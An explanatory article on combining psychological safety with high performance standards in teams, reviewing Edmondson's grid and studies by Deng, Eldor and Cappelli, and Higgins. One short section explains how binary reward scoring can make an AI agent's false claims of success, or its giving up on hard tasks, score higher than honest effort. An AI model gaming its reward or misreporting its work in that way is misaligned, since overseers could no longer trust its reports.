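# Combining psychological safety with high performance standards, in human teams and in the training of AI agents

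## What do psychological safety and high standards mean, and why combine them?

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit mistakes, ask for help or disagree without being humiliated or punished. Accountability means expecting to answer for one's work against a known standard. Organizations that do difficult or dangerous work want both, since they need people to do the job well and to report what goes wrong. But strengthening one may weaken the other. Team members may stop caring about errors if every error is forgiven, and they will soon stop reporting errors if managers punish every one. Developers who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem when they decide how to score a system that reports its own failure.

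### Safety to speak up

Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis wrote in 1965 about the psychological safety people need before they can change how they work. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School gave the definition used today, a shared belief that the team is safe for "interpersonal risk taking". A person who admits an error or asks for help takes such a risk, because they may look incompetent to the people who decide on promotions. Team members take the shared belief that the team is safe for granted and rarely discuss it.

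In her earlier research, two nurses at the same hospital described very different teams. One explained that mistakes are serious because the drugs are toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". The other said, "You get put on trial!" The first nurse gave the high stakes as a reason to speak up, so her remark already combined candor with a demanding standard.

To measure the belief, Edmondson asked members of 51 teams at an office-furniture maker how accurately seven statements, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team," described their team. Separately, managers who received each team's work rated how well the team learned and performed. Teams with higher safety scores tended to get better ratings on both, with a correlation of 0.60 for learning behavior, such as seeking feedback, and 0.47 for performance (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But she surveyed one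 company at one point in time, so we can't tell from these correlations which came first. Teams that are doing well may find it easier to be frank.

The 1999 paper warned against reading "safety" as permissiveness or constant good cheer. It also distinguished safety from cohesiveness, because members of close-knit groups can become less willing to challenge one another. In her 2018 book *The Fearless Organization*, Edmondson describes companies whose staff complain about their own brand of "nice". People agree politely in the meeting, disagree afterwards in the hallway, and then don't carry out what they discussed. A team like that may be pleasant to work in, but it has little psychological safety.

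Psychological safety is also not the same as comfort. On a Stanford podcast, Abrahams and Edmondson (2024) discussed the kinds of things safety helps people say, such as "I made a mistake," "I need help," and "I disagree with you." Edmondson's point was that these are still hard to say. Being in a safe team changes what the speaker expects to happen next.

Psychological safety also doesn't guarantee anyone a job. Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey, a management professor, listed protection from layoffs among the common misconceptions in a Harvard Business Review article, which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarized in *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*. Someone can speak freely and still be laid off, as long as speaking up wasn't the reason. But when a company is cutting staff, employees may find it hard to believe that asking an awkward question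 plays no part in who is let go.

### Answering for the work

Many people, by contrast, hear accountability as a threat. In *Accountability vs. Psychological Safety*, an episode of Your Brain at Work, Edmondson observed that when managers talk about holding someone accountable, they often mean that something bad will happen to that person. If they do mean that, she argued, it becomes smart to hide the truth. Punishing people for missing a target also teaches them to set a lower one next time.

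Having to answer for one's work is broader than being blamed. A person explains what they did, against a standard that everyone knew beforehand, and the explanation may lead to help, a better procedure, praise or a sanction. Blame is a judgment of fault, and people can make it without a standard or a chance for the person to explain. Edmondson uses an informal poll to show how often people confuse the two. In *How fearless organizations succeed*, she describes asking managers, scientists and salespeople what share of failures in their organizations deserve blame, and they usually say 1% to 4%. When she asks what share people *treat* as blameworthy, they say 70% to 90%. These are guesses from audiences, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if they were exaggerating a lot.

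Psychological safety doesn't rule out punishment. Edmondson (2019), in *The Role of Psychological Safety*, argued that fair responses to dangerous or sloppy behavior, including firing, strengthen psychological safety because people can admit an honest error more easily when they know which behavior will be punished. Slides that the researcher Monica Higgins presented for the Wexner Foundation reproduce one hospital executive's list of blameworthy acts. The list includes reckless behavior, knowingly violating standards and failing to learn over time, but not making or reporting an error.

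Edmondson defines accountability as psychological ownership, an internal commitment to doing the job well. That is a state of mind, whereas having to answer for work is an arrangement between people, and either can exist without the other. A conscientious night nurse may do careful work that nobody checks. Other workers may have to answer to a standard of sorts that they have no reason to care about. David Rock, the other speaker in the Your Brain at Work episode, recalled that many employers bought software to count keystrokes at the start of the pandemic, and that sales of "mouse jigglers", gadgets that keep a cursor moving, then rose almost as fast.

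### The grid

Edmondson's way of putting safety and standards together is a two-by-two grid.

| | Low standards | High standards |
|---|---|---|
| **High psychological safety** | Comfort zone | Learning zone |
| **Low psychological safety** | Apathy zone | Anxiety zone |

Edmondson describes people in the apathy zone as having quit and stayed. For example, a clerk in a records office might notice that a form asks for the wrong date. The supervisor would snub the clerk for pointing it out, and there would be no reward for fixing it, so the clerk keeps filing the form.

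A web-design team in the comfort zone might be late with a site for the third time. Everyone would say so openly and nobody would mind hearing it, but nobody would ask when the site will be ready. Rock described similar companies, where people say the place is like a family and that there is no accountability.

Edmondson's study of 16 cardiac surgery teams includes an example of the anxiety zone. The teams were learning to repair hearts through a small incision instead of opening the breastbone. The surgeon could no longer see everything directly, so someone else had to watch a clamp inside the patient, visible only on live X-ray images, and call a halt if it moved. A nurse on one team, where standards were high, told Edmondson that saying "stop" to the surgeon felt impossible, and that she might whisper it to a junior doctor instead. Members of many other teams doing the same operation said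 that of course they would speak up, because the procedure required it. The anxiety zone worries Edmondson most, and she writes that it keeps her up at night in a passage of the book reproduced in Leading Blog's *The Fearless Organization* (2019).

Children's Hospital and Clinics in Minneapolis fits the description of the learning zone. Julie Morath, whose list of blameworthy acts Higgins reproduced, became its chief operating officer in 1999. Edmondson tells the story to show how a leader builds psychological safety, but it also involves a high standard, since Morath's stated goal was 100 percent patient safety. She began by making errors easier to talk about. She told staff that hospital care is a complex system prone to breakdowns, replaced the word "investigation" with "study", and asked people whether the past week had been as safe for their patients as they would have liked. A "blameless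 reporting" policy let them report risks and failures in confidence. After a failure, people from several disciplines met to work out what had contributed to it, so the event still had to be explained. The Wexner Foundation slides add that leaders should expect things to look worse before they look better, which makes sense because a hospital that starts hearing about its errors will seem to have more of them. Edmondson's account is a case history with no comparison hospital, so it illustrates the learning zone well but can't show how much of any improvement came from combining psychological safety with high standards.

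The grid first appeared in 2008, in Edmondson's Harvard Business Review article "The Competitive Imperative of Learning". The version that Higgins's slides credit to that article has psychological safety on one axis and "Accountability for Demanding Goals" on the other. Edmondson published the grid again in *Teaming* (2012), then modified it for *The Fearless Organization* (2018). In the modified version, as PathWise reproduces it, the second axis runs from low to high standards. The new label suits the book's argument, which disputes some managers' suspicion that psychological safety means relaxing performance standards. In the conversation with Rock, Edmondson went back to calling the axis accountability, but by then she meant ownership.

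Versions of this grid have used three second axes that measure different things. A company can set a high standard, for example, without holding anyone accountable for missing it. If the axis is ownership, in the sense of a genuine commitment to excellent work, it is unsurprising that committed people who also speak freely tend to do well. The grid's claim is more surprising and easier to test when the second axis is something a manager can set.

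### What the grid claims

In *How fearless organizations succeed*, Edmondson writes that psychological safety takes off the brakes, but "it's not the fuel that powers the car". Leaders also have to set high standards and inspire and enable people to reach them. *Building a culture of learning at work*, an article in strategy+business, similarly argues that removing the fear of challenging authority doesn't give anyone a motive to challenge it.

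In 1999, Edmondson proposed that psychological safety affects whether a team satisfies its customers only indirectly, by making people more willing to ask, report and experiment, which improves the work. These activities also take time and may not produce results. She thought they were less useful to a team on a machine-paced assembly line, which gets feedback from the task itself, than to a team designing a new product.

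Readers can take the grid to make three separate claims, and it pays to keep them apart.

One claim is that safety and standards are independent. The book calls them "two separate, equally important dimensions". In its weak form, the claim is only that all four kinds of team exist, which the examples make easy to believe. Edmondson doesn't hold the strong form, that you can't infer anything about a team's standards from how safe it feels. She told Rock that the dimensions "may not be perfectly orthogonal", meaning they may be somewhat related, and her own reasoning suggests why. A motivated person who can't safely ask for help will either leave or stop feeling accountable, so an anxious team may become more apathetic over time. Her 1999 survey offers a small hint about the size of the link. Team scores on its scale of internal motivation, which had items such as feeling bad after performing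 below par, had a correlation of just 0.15 with psychological safety.

Another claim is that raising either safety or standards improves a team's results, whatever the level of the other.

The most ambitious claim is that each helps *more* when the other is high. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a short equation shows what it adds. Let S be 1 for a team with high psychological safety and 0 for one with low safety. Let H be 1 for high standards and 0 for low. Then performance P is

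P = b₀ + b₁S + b₂H + b₃(S × H)

Here b₀ is the performance of an apathetic team, b₁ is what safety adds when standards are low, and b₂ is what high standards add when safety is low. The product S × H equals 1 only when both are high, so b₃ is the extra gain or loss from having them together. With invented numbers, the four zones come out like this:

| Equation | Apathy | Comfort | Anxiety | Learning |
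|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction: 2 + S + 2H | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Positive interaction: 2 + S + 2H + 3(S × H) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Negative interaction: 2 + S + 2H − 2(S × H) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Brakes and fuel only: 2 + 3(S × H) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

With no interaction, safety adds 1 point for any team. With the positive interaction, it adds 1 point when standards are low (3 − 2) and 4 points when they are high (8 − 4). With the negative interaction, it adds 1 point when standards are low and subtracts 1 point when they are high, and the anxiety zone scores highest.

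Teams in the learning zone, which have both safety and high standards, would do best even if safety and standards each helped independently. Finding that these teams do best therefore doesn't show that the two strengthen each other. To show that, a study has to compare all four kinds of team and test whether safety makes a bigger difference among teams with high standards. This is hard if safe teams nearly always have high standards too, because then there are few comfortable or anxious teams to compare.

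The car metaphor, taken literally, corresponds to the last row of the table, because a car moves only if it has fuel and the brakes are off. That would make the interaction claim true and the claim that each factor helps separately false, so a reader who likes both the metaphor and the grid can't assume that all three claims are true together.

The grid is a conceptual model. Edmondson's 1999 survey, the main data behind her account of psychological safety, did not measure how high a team's standards were, so it couldn't have tested the combination. Field studies have since tried to test it, and not all of their results support the grid. *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022) found that the best combination in New York City schools was relatively low safety with relatively high felt accountability.

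### Reward in the training of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built on a model like those behind chatbots, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as searching files, editing code and running tests. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. Anything the developer wants but leaves out of the score doesn't affect that adjustment. Suppose a finished task scores 1 and anything else scores 0. An agent that truthfully reports that it couldn't fix a bug then gets the same score as one that hands in a broken fix. If the scoring procedure sometimes accepts a false report of success, lying scores higher on average than telling the truth. *Confronting the Tension Between Learning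 and Performance* (Edmondson and Singer, 2008) describes a similar incentive in human organizations, where people have a reason to hide mistakes because success is typically rewarded and failure punished. A trainer can weaken that incentive by giving some credit for an admitted failure, but beyond a point that can be calculated, the agent scores better by giving up than by attempting a hard task. The trainer can't avoid choosing how much credit to give, because a scoring rule with no provision for admitted failures still gives them a score, usually 0.

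## Does feeling safe make people work less hard?

In Edmondson's car metaphor, psychological safety releases the brakes but doesn't change the fuel, which is motivation. Some researchers suspect that safety also reduces motivation. An engineer who is afraid of looking foolish in front of her team may stay late to check a drawing again. Without that fear, she will probably be quicker to admit that the drawing is wrong, but she may also be less likely to stay late to check it.

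Much of the debate rests on two papers that studied different things. *Slacking Off in Comfort* (Deng, Leung and colleagues, 2019) looked at how much time people put into their work, while *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) looked at how well people did the standard parts of their jobs.

### Two paths that pull against each other

Deng and colleagues proposed that psychological safety lowers both group members' fear of failure and their motivation to work. Being less afraid would lead them to speak up and try things more, but lower motivation would partly offset this, because people who put less effort into a job are less likely to suggest improvements to it.

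A survey of 80 work groups in China, with 347 employees, tested the idea. The groups came from two pooled samples and had 2 to 13 members each. Supervisors rated how much each group learned and how readily its members raised ideas and concerns, which researchers call voice. Groups that felt safer had less fear of failure, and less fear was associated with more voice and learning. But they also reported lower motivation, which was associated with less voice and learning.

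Overall, safety was only weakly correlated with voice (0.03) and learning (0.10), and neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Deng and colleagues concluded that the two paths cancel each other out.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose that raising a group's safety by one point lowers its fear of failure by 0.5 points, and that each point of fear costs the group 0.4 points of voice. The path through fear then adds

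(−0.5) × (−0.4) = +0.20

points of voice. Suppose the same rise in safety lowers motivation by 0.4 points, and each point of motivation is worth 0.4 points of voice. The path through motivation then contributes

(−0.4) × (+0.4) = −0.16

and the total effect is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. A manager who saw only the total would conclude that safety does nothing. If she could find some other way to keep motivation steady, though, she would get the whole 0.20.

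A survey would also find a total near zero if safety had no effect at all, so the argument depends on measuring each path properly, which is hard to do. *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, a paper on the statistics of indirect effects, discusses the assumption that nothing unmeasured influences both the middle step and the outcome. Suppose some of the 80 groups had more interesting work. Their members would work longer hours and also offer more ideas, and the analysis would make it look as if the longer hours had produced the ideas.

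The total is also uncertain, because with 80 groups, an observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. Even the top of that range is far below the 0.60 that Edmondson found between safety and learning behavior at the furniture maker. The two surveys differed in country, raters and types of group, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

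Deng and colleagues measured motivation by asking employees five questions about their own time commitment. One was "Among my coworkers, I'm always the first to arrive and the last to leave." This is an odd item to average across a group, since only one person can be the first to arrive. It also doesn't distinguish people who stay because they care about the work from people who stay because they are afraid to be seen leaving. If safer groups score lower, part of the difference may be that people spend less time at their desks just to be seen.

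Deng and colleagues thought safety would lower motivation because people in safe groups feel less accountable. However, they didn't measure accountability and called for later research to examine it.

### What the student groups did

Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether safety *causes* people to put in less time. They put 288 undergraduates in China into 96 groups of three, made some groups safe and others unsafe, and gave them a creative task. They recorded how long the groups spent and scored their ideas for fluency (how many there were), flexibility (how many different kinds) and originality. They also compared individualistic groups, whose members think of themselves mainly as separate people, with collectivistic groups, whose members put the group first.

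In collectivistic groups, safety reduced fear of failure, and the ideas became more original and varied. In individualistic groups, it reduced motivation, and the students spent less time and produced fewer ideas. The authors wrote that for individualistic groups low safety is "actually desirable for maintaining work motivation".

The experiment produced both paths, but in different groups. The gain and the loss did not cancel out within any group, which would have to happen to explain the survey's near-zero totals. A manager of a collectivistic team could even see the result as good news, because the gain came without the loss in that group.

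The bigger difficulty is how the researchers made groups feel unsafe. Members of the unsafe groups monitored one another, and in a practice round each of these groups had to pick its worst performer, criticize that person and send them out of the room. Unsurprisingly, students worked longer after that, but the reason is unclear. They may have feared humiliation, or they may simply have been responding to being watched by their teammates.

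Being watched by people who will judge your work is a form of accountability. The experiment therefore lowered safety and raised accountability at the same time, so it roughly compares the anxiety zone with the comfort zone on Edmondson's grid. We can't infer from it what would happen if a manager kept the monitoring but dropped the humiliation, as most advocates of psychological safety would recommend. Testing that would take four kinds of group: safe and monitored, safe and unmonitored, unsafe and monitored, and unsafe and unmonitored.

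Deng and colleagues proposed keeping some group accountability alongside psychological safety, which is close to what Edmondson advises, but they didn't test this remedy in their study.

In a doctoral thesis, *Exploring the opposing mechanisms underlying the effects of psychological safety* (2013), Deng surveyed 294 employees in 67 teams and found the same two paths. The helpful path appeared only in teams with a strong "prevention focus", a concern with avoiding mistakes more than with making gains. That makes sense, since people who worry a lot about mistakes have more fear for safety to reduce. The harmful path, in which safety lowers effort and so reduces voice and learning, appeared only in teams with low job demands.

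This is roughly what the grid would predict, since a team with high safety and an undemanding job is in or near the comfort zone. But job demands are not quite the same as performance standards, because a job can be exhausting even if nobody cares how well people do it. The thesis shares its model and design with the 2019 article, including a smaller experiment with 156 students in 52 teams, and may share some of its data. It therefore adds detail to the same line of research but doesn't independently confirm the findings.

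### Too safe for routine work?

Neither outcome in Deng's survey was ordinary task performance. A group could speak up less and still process its invoices on time. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli looked at in-role performance, meaning how well people carry out the tasks in their job description. They reported five studies.

| Study | Setting | Sample | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 knowledge-based companies | 474 employees | Supervisors' ratings |
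| 2 | One hospital | 301 nurses | Appraisal ratings |
| 3 | Biomedical start-up setting | 365 employees | Supervisors' ratings |
| 4 | High-tech company | 82 units | Supervisors' ratings of each unit's proficiency |
| 5 | Retail chain | 229 stores over four years, giving 800 store-years | Service scores from secret shoppers, and revenue per hour |

The studies by Eldor and colleagues are better designed than Deng's survey in some ways. They used data from more than one source, collected at two or more points in time. The retail study used secret shoppers, who are hired to pose as customers and score the service, so it doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion.

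The researchers reported that moving from low to moderate psychological safety was associated with better performance, but that performance began to fall at high levels of safety. In the last three studies, they also tested collective accountability, the shared experience among group members of having to answer for their decisions and actions. They reported that it weakened the decline.

They argued that a very safe climate draws people's attention toward new and interesting tasks and away from routine ones, an explanation that has little to do with laziness. Holding people accountable, in their view, helps remind them of the routine work. A very safe climate may also encourage people to experiment with procedures they ought to follow as written. Peter Cappelli gave an example to Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's publication: "you don't want your nurse trying something different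 in how they administer medicine."

This matters widely only if most work is routine. As evidence that it is, the paper cites American data on the working styles that 923 occupations require. Innovation was among the top five requirements in only 20 of them. But an occupation can require little innovation and still depend on people speaking up. An airline mechanic follows a checklist all day, but it is very important that he says so when he may have left a bolt loose.

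Cappelli's second explanation, also given to Knowledge at Wharton, is that people may feel extremely safe only when they expect no serious consequences for poor work. This is much closer to Deng's argument about accountability. Cappelli asked whether anyone could get a bad appraisal they deserved from their boss and still feel psychologically safe. By Edmondson's definition they could, if they still felt able to report their next mistake, so part of this disagreement is about what "psychologically safe" means.

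News coverage turned the argument about attention into one about effort. Thier's (2023) Fortune article, *If you make your employees feel too comfortable*, reported the findings under a headline saying that employees "just won't work as hard". The five studies measured how well people performed, but not how hard they worked or how distracted they were.

### How to find a curve

A straight line can't rise and then fall, so researchers who suspect a curve often add a squared term to their equation. With S for a person's safety score and P for performance, the equation becomes

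P = b₀ + b₁S + b₂S²

The sign of b₂ gives the direction of the bend. If b₂ is negative, each extra point of safety adds less than the one before, and eventually the curve turns down, giving an inverted U. If b₂ is positive, the curve bends upward. The turning point is where the slope, b₁ + 2b₂S, reaches zero, which happens at

S = −b₁ / (2b₂)

In the invented example P = 2 + 1.2S − 0.1S², where S is safety on a scale from 1 to 7, P peaks at S = 1.2 / 0.2 = 6.

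| Safety score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted performance | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

The curve turns down after 6, but the predicted loss from 6 to 7 is 0.1 points, compared with a gain of 2.5 points from 1 to 6. And if only a handful of people score above 6, there is very little data behind that predicted loss. A squared term produces a symmetrical arch, so once the data in the middle of the scale start to level off, the curve has to come down on the other side, whether or not the people with the highest scores perform any worse. Someone who looked only at the turning point would therefore report a decline that nobody had observed.

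To show a real decline, researchers need enough people beyond the turning point to fit a separate line to their data, and that line has to slope clearly downward. They should also report how uncertain the slope is. Otherwise the result may just be diminishing returns, where extra safety helps less and less but never does harm.

Cappelli and his colleagues relied mainly on plots made with kernel regularized least squares. Unlike a squared term, this method doesn't force the relationship into an arch or any other shape chosen in advance. It estimates performance at each level of safety largely from people with similar scores, then calculates how steeply performance is rising or falling at that level. But its estimates still rest on little data at levels of safety where there are hardly any people.

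### Geraghty's critique

The paper's most persistent critic is Tom Geraghty, a consultant whose company sells training in psychological safety. He has a commercial reason to dislike the conclusion that companies can have too much of it. But many of his objections concern numbers and plots in the published article, which other readers can check.

In *Nonlinear PS & Performance*, Geraghty argues that *The Limits of Psychological Safety* confuses psychological safety with low standards and the avoidance of conflict. He also objects to its treatment of nursing as routine work. In an earlier version of his assessment, published under the same title as the paper, he pointed out that the purpose of psychological safety in a hospital is to help people report errors and raise concerns. Giving a drug by the protocol is routine, as Cappelli says, but nurses also do less routine work, such as noticing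 that two drugs come in nearly identical vials and telling someone, which an annual appraisal may not pick up. None of the five studies rated how well people adapted to problems or took the initiative, which is where safety should help most.

His statistical objections are more damaging. In the updated assessment, also titled *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, Geraghty's team note that the plots show the slope of performance, not performance itself. Three of the studies report the percentile at which the slope turns negative, and it is the 97th or higher. The slope is positive between the average score and that point. In a sample of 474 people, only about 14 would score above the 97th percentile.

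Thier put the turning point for those 474 employees at the 80th percentile, which would leave about 95 people above it. The 80th percentile may be where the benefit of more safety starts to shrink, and the 97th where the effect becomes negative. People in between would then still do better with more safety, but by a smaller margin.

The method can also create a false downturn at the top of the safety scale. Its developers have warned that where data are sparse, its estimates drift toward the average of the whole sample. If performance has been rising with safety, people at the top of the scale perform above average, so an estimate that drifts toward the average will slope downward even if performance doesn't decline. The method supplies a margin of error for the slope in that region, but according to Geraghty's team, Eldor and colleagues reported neither that nor a test of the downturn.

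The squared terms that the authors gave as supporting evidence seem to count against an inverted U, which requires a negative squared term. Geraghty's team found that the terms were positive for six of the seven outcomes in the paper.

In the earlier version, Geraghty raised a problem with the safety scores too. If the belief is shared, coworkers should give similar answers about it, but in several of the studies their agreement was below the recommended level. A unit's average score is misleading when, for example, half its members feel safe and the other half don't.

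The table of descriptive statistics for the third study repeats the one for the second, so the third study's figures are missing. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli named an online project for their data, but it contained no data files when Geraghty's team looked in November 2026. Without the data, nobody else can settle whether the downturn is real. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli do not appear to have published a reply to any of this.

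Geraghty's team conclude that the published evidence neither establishes a decline in performance at high levels of safety nor rules one out, which seems right. However, others have repeated the finding of a decline without that doubt. In AHRQ PSNet's *The limits of psychological safety* (2023), the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality told people who work on patient safety that performance rises with safety up to a point and then declines. *How safe is too safe?* (Cangiano, 2026) treats this inverted U as the most direct evidence available and goes on to explain it.

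That explanation is useful even if the evidence is weak, because it shows how Deng's opposed paths could produce a curve. Cangiano argues that the first big reduction in interpersonal risk does the most good, since it brings out information that people had been holding back. Later reductions add less because the main barriers have already gone. The total effect could then fall if each increase in safety also did a fixed amount of harm, such as slightly weakening discipline. For example, if four successive increases bring benefits of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 points and each does 1 point of harm, the net changes are +3, +1, 0 and −0.5, so the total rises, levels off and then dips. These numbers are invented, and where the dip comes, if it comes at all, depends on harms that nobody has measured.

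Cappelli advises companies to stop pushing managers to maximize psychological safety, because "good enough is good enough". He may be right that many firms would gain more from working on something else. But if performance keeps rising with safety from the average up to the 97th percentile, his data give most teams no reason to worry about having too much.

### Does accountability rescue performance?

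The accountability result doesn't depend on an inverted U. If people in safe groups neglect routine work only when nobody has to answer for it, groups that feel safer should perform worse where accountability is low, and the harm should shrink where accountability is high.

Eldor and colleagues reported this pattern, but Geraghty's team found weaker support for it in the published models. Of the four outcomes they checked across the three studies that tested accountability, only one had the predicted slope at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the study of 82 high-tech units, the slope was positive, although the article's text describes a decrease.

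The retail chain study provides the strongest evidence of the five, and Geraghty's team agree. Among stores with low collective accountability, those with more psychological safety tended to have lower service scores and lower revenue per hour. Neither measure came from employees or their managers, so a supervisor's bias against a talkative team can't explain the result. But the study covered one company, and the researchers only observed the stores, so a weak manager might be the cause of a store's relaxed staff, low accountability and poor sales.

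In the grid's equation, this result would make b₁, the effect of safety when standards are low, negative and the interaction b₃ positive. None of the invented examples in the grid's table had a negative b₁. A negative b₁ means that teams in the comfort zone do worse than teams in the apathy zone. Edmondson's usual account doesn't go that far, and a manager reading her would not expect a comfortable team to improve if people became more afraid.

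### What is left of the claim about effort

Neither paper tested the full popular claim that feeling safe makes people work less hard and that they do the job worse as a result. Deng and colleagues measured time commitment but not routine performance, which Eldor and colleagues did measure, though without measuring effort.

The first link has some experimental support. Among individualistic student groups, the safe ones spent less time on the task than groups whose members had just watched each other, named a loser and sent that person out of the room. The harsh treatment as a whole probably kept those groups working longer, but it is unknown how much of the effect came from the loss of safety. A few minutes in a laboratory are also weak evidence of what people do after a year under such a manager, when the better workers may have left.

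Other evidence suggests that safety increases motivation. Edmondson's 1999 survey found a small positive correlation between safety and internal motivation, and *Self-Determination Theory and Accountant Employees' Psychological Wellbeing* cites earlier research in which psychological safety increased people's engagement with their work. These findings can be consistent with Deng's because the questions were so different. Someone who feels bad about a sloppy report but leaves at five would count as motivated on Edmondson's scale and score low on Deng's. A hospital or a software firm would usually prefer her to a colleague who stays until eight and hides his errors.

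The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that safety can reduce effort or attention when little else keeps people on task. Deng found the loss of effort only in undemanding jobs, and the retail stores did worse with more safety only where accountability was low. Both results are correlational and neither has been independently replicated, but they come from different countries and research teams, used different measures, and fit the ordinary idea of a comfort zone. They also imply that raising demands or accountability could prevent the problem without making people feel less safe. That remedy is uncertain, though, because Higgins and colleagues found that New York City schools with high levels of both safety and accountability did worse than the rest.

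## Do teams do best with both safety and accountability?

The most direct field test of the combination comes from New York City's public schools. Higgins and colleagues analyzed more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers in 545 schools over three years, about 100 per school each year. The teachers answered questions about how safe they felt at their school and how much they felt they had to answer for their work, which is called felt accountability. The researchers then checked whether each school met Adequate Yearly Progress, a federal target that depended on students' test scores.

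According to Higgins's slides for the Wexner Foundation, which predate the article, the researchers adjusted for schools' prior performance, because schools that do well one year tend to do well the next. They also adjusted for physical safety and for students' race, poverty, special educational needs and command of English.

The researchers expected safety and accountability each to help schools meet the target. Schools whose teachers felt more accountable were more likely to meet it, but schools whose teachers felt safer were *less* likely to. The best combination over time was relatively low safety with relatively high accountability.

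Schools with that combination lie toward the anxiety zone on Edmondson's grid. These findings give the principal of a tense, demanding school no reason to think that making teachers feel safer would make the school more likely to meet its target. A simple reading of the grid would recommend doing so, because it would expect schools in the learning zone to do best. However, the findings don't imply that schools with high levels of both did worst. Teachers' accountability went with better results, so those schools may well have done better than schools where teachers felt safe but not very accountable.

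### Safety can help accountability and still lower the total

However, Higgins's slides report that safety had "an accelerating effect" on the benefit of accountability over time, which seems to support the grid.

Both findings can be true. Take the grid's equation again, with H now standing for high felt accountability:

P = b₀ + b₁S + b₂H + b₃(S × H)

Accountability is worth b₂ in a school with low safety and b₂ + b₃ in a school with high safety. If b₃ is positive, safety makes accountability more useful. But moving an accountable school from low to high safety changes its performance by b₁ + b₃, so the learning zone beats the anxiety zone only if b₁ + b₃ is above zero. If b₁ is negative, a positive b₃ may be too small to make up for it. The invented equation P = 4 − 2S + 2H + (S × H) gives these scores:

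| | Low accountability | High accountability | Gain from accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High safety** | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Low safety** | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Accountability adds 3 points where teachers feel safe and 2 where they don't, yet the school with low safety and high accountability has the highest score. A researcher who tested only the interaction would report that safety and accountability strengthen each other. A principal who raised both because of that report would lose a point.

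The word "accelerating" is also consistent with another explanation. Schools with high levels of both might have started further behind and improved faster, but not caught up within three years. If so, a longer study could find that a different group of schools performed best.

### Talk that doesn't move the work

Higgins and colleagues explain the result by what people pay attention to. Teachers have little time together, and feeling safe to say anything doesn't help them choose what to discuss. Without accountability to direct the conversation, the school may become a "complaining zone" instead of a practice zone. At a staff meeting, for example, teachers might talk candidly about the parking lot and the photocopier for forty minutes and never get to why half of the seventh grade can't add fractions, so test scores wouldn't change.

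This explains fairly well why safety might do little good, or even some harm, in schools where teachers don't feel accountable. It explains less well why the schools with accountable teachers did better when safety was relatively low, because those teachers already had a reason to talk about fractions. Perhaps free discussion takes up time even in those schools. The researchers proposed the explanation after an unexpected result, and they call for research on attention. Observers could test it by sitting in on meetings and recording what teachers discuss.

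### How much the schools can tell us

Schools in this study's "low" safety condition scored 2.6 on a four-point scale, slightly above the midpoint of 2.5, so the study compares moderately safe schools with safer ones. If performance rises steeply as a workplace goes from frightening to tolerable and then levels off, these data would not show the rise. The results don't suggest that making a school frightening would improve performance.

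The outcome was crude, too, because a school either met the target or didn't. Suppose the target was for 60% of students to pass a test. A school that went from 35% to 55% would fail, while one that fell from 75% to 65% would succeed. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the target is controversial. It is also a strange way to judge psychological safety, which Edmondson proposed to explain how teams learn. A school can raise its test scores by drilling students on old test questions, which doesn't require teachers to admit any mistakes.

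The result was different for student engagement. An earlier paper by Weiner and Higgins (2017), cited in the Wexner Foundation slides, found that students were more engaged in their academic work when the adults in the school felt psychologically safe.

The study was also observational. Adjusting for prior performance accounts for schools that were already weak, but not for changes that affected both safety and scores. A new principal at a struggling school might start by repairing morale, so teachers would feel safer while scores were still falling. A strict principal might push out several poor teachers, which could raise scores and make the remaining staff more guarded. In both cases, safety and scores would move in opposite directions even if safety did not lower scores.

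Another limit is that most teachers spend the day alone with a class, so they depend on one another much less than a surgeon and a nurse do during an operation. If safety helps mainly by getting people to share information their colleagues need, it has less to offer people who work separately. The survey also asked about the school as a whole. A math teacher may speak freely with the other math teachers but say nothing in front of the principal, and a schoolwide average can't show that difference.

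### The average across many workplaces

Most other research finds that safer teams perform better. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples, covering over 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups, in a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of many studies. These are some of the average correlations between safety and other things that the studies measured:

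| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behavior | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Engagement with work | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

These figures are higher than the correlations that researchers actually observed, because Frazier and colleagues corrected them for unreliable questionnaires. Random error in a measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The usual correction is

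corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. For groups, the observed correlation with task performance was 0.24. If both measures had a reliability of 0.83, the corrected figure would be 0.24 / 0.83 = 0.29.

A correlation of 0.29 means that differences in safety are associated with about 8% of the variation in performance between groups (0.29² ≈ 0.08). The link is clearly positive, and modest but useful. Safety is much more strongly linked to learning, as Edmondson's theory would predict.

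For individuals, the link with performance depends heavily on how performance was measured. The correlation was 0.40 when someone rated the person's work, but only 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure, such as performance in a course. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half of 1% of the variation. The average correlation was also higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19), so researchers or journals may have held back weak results.

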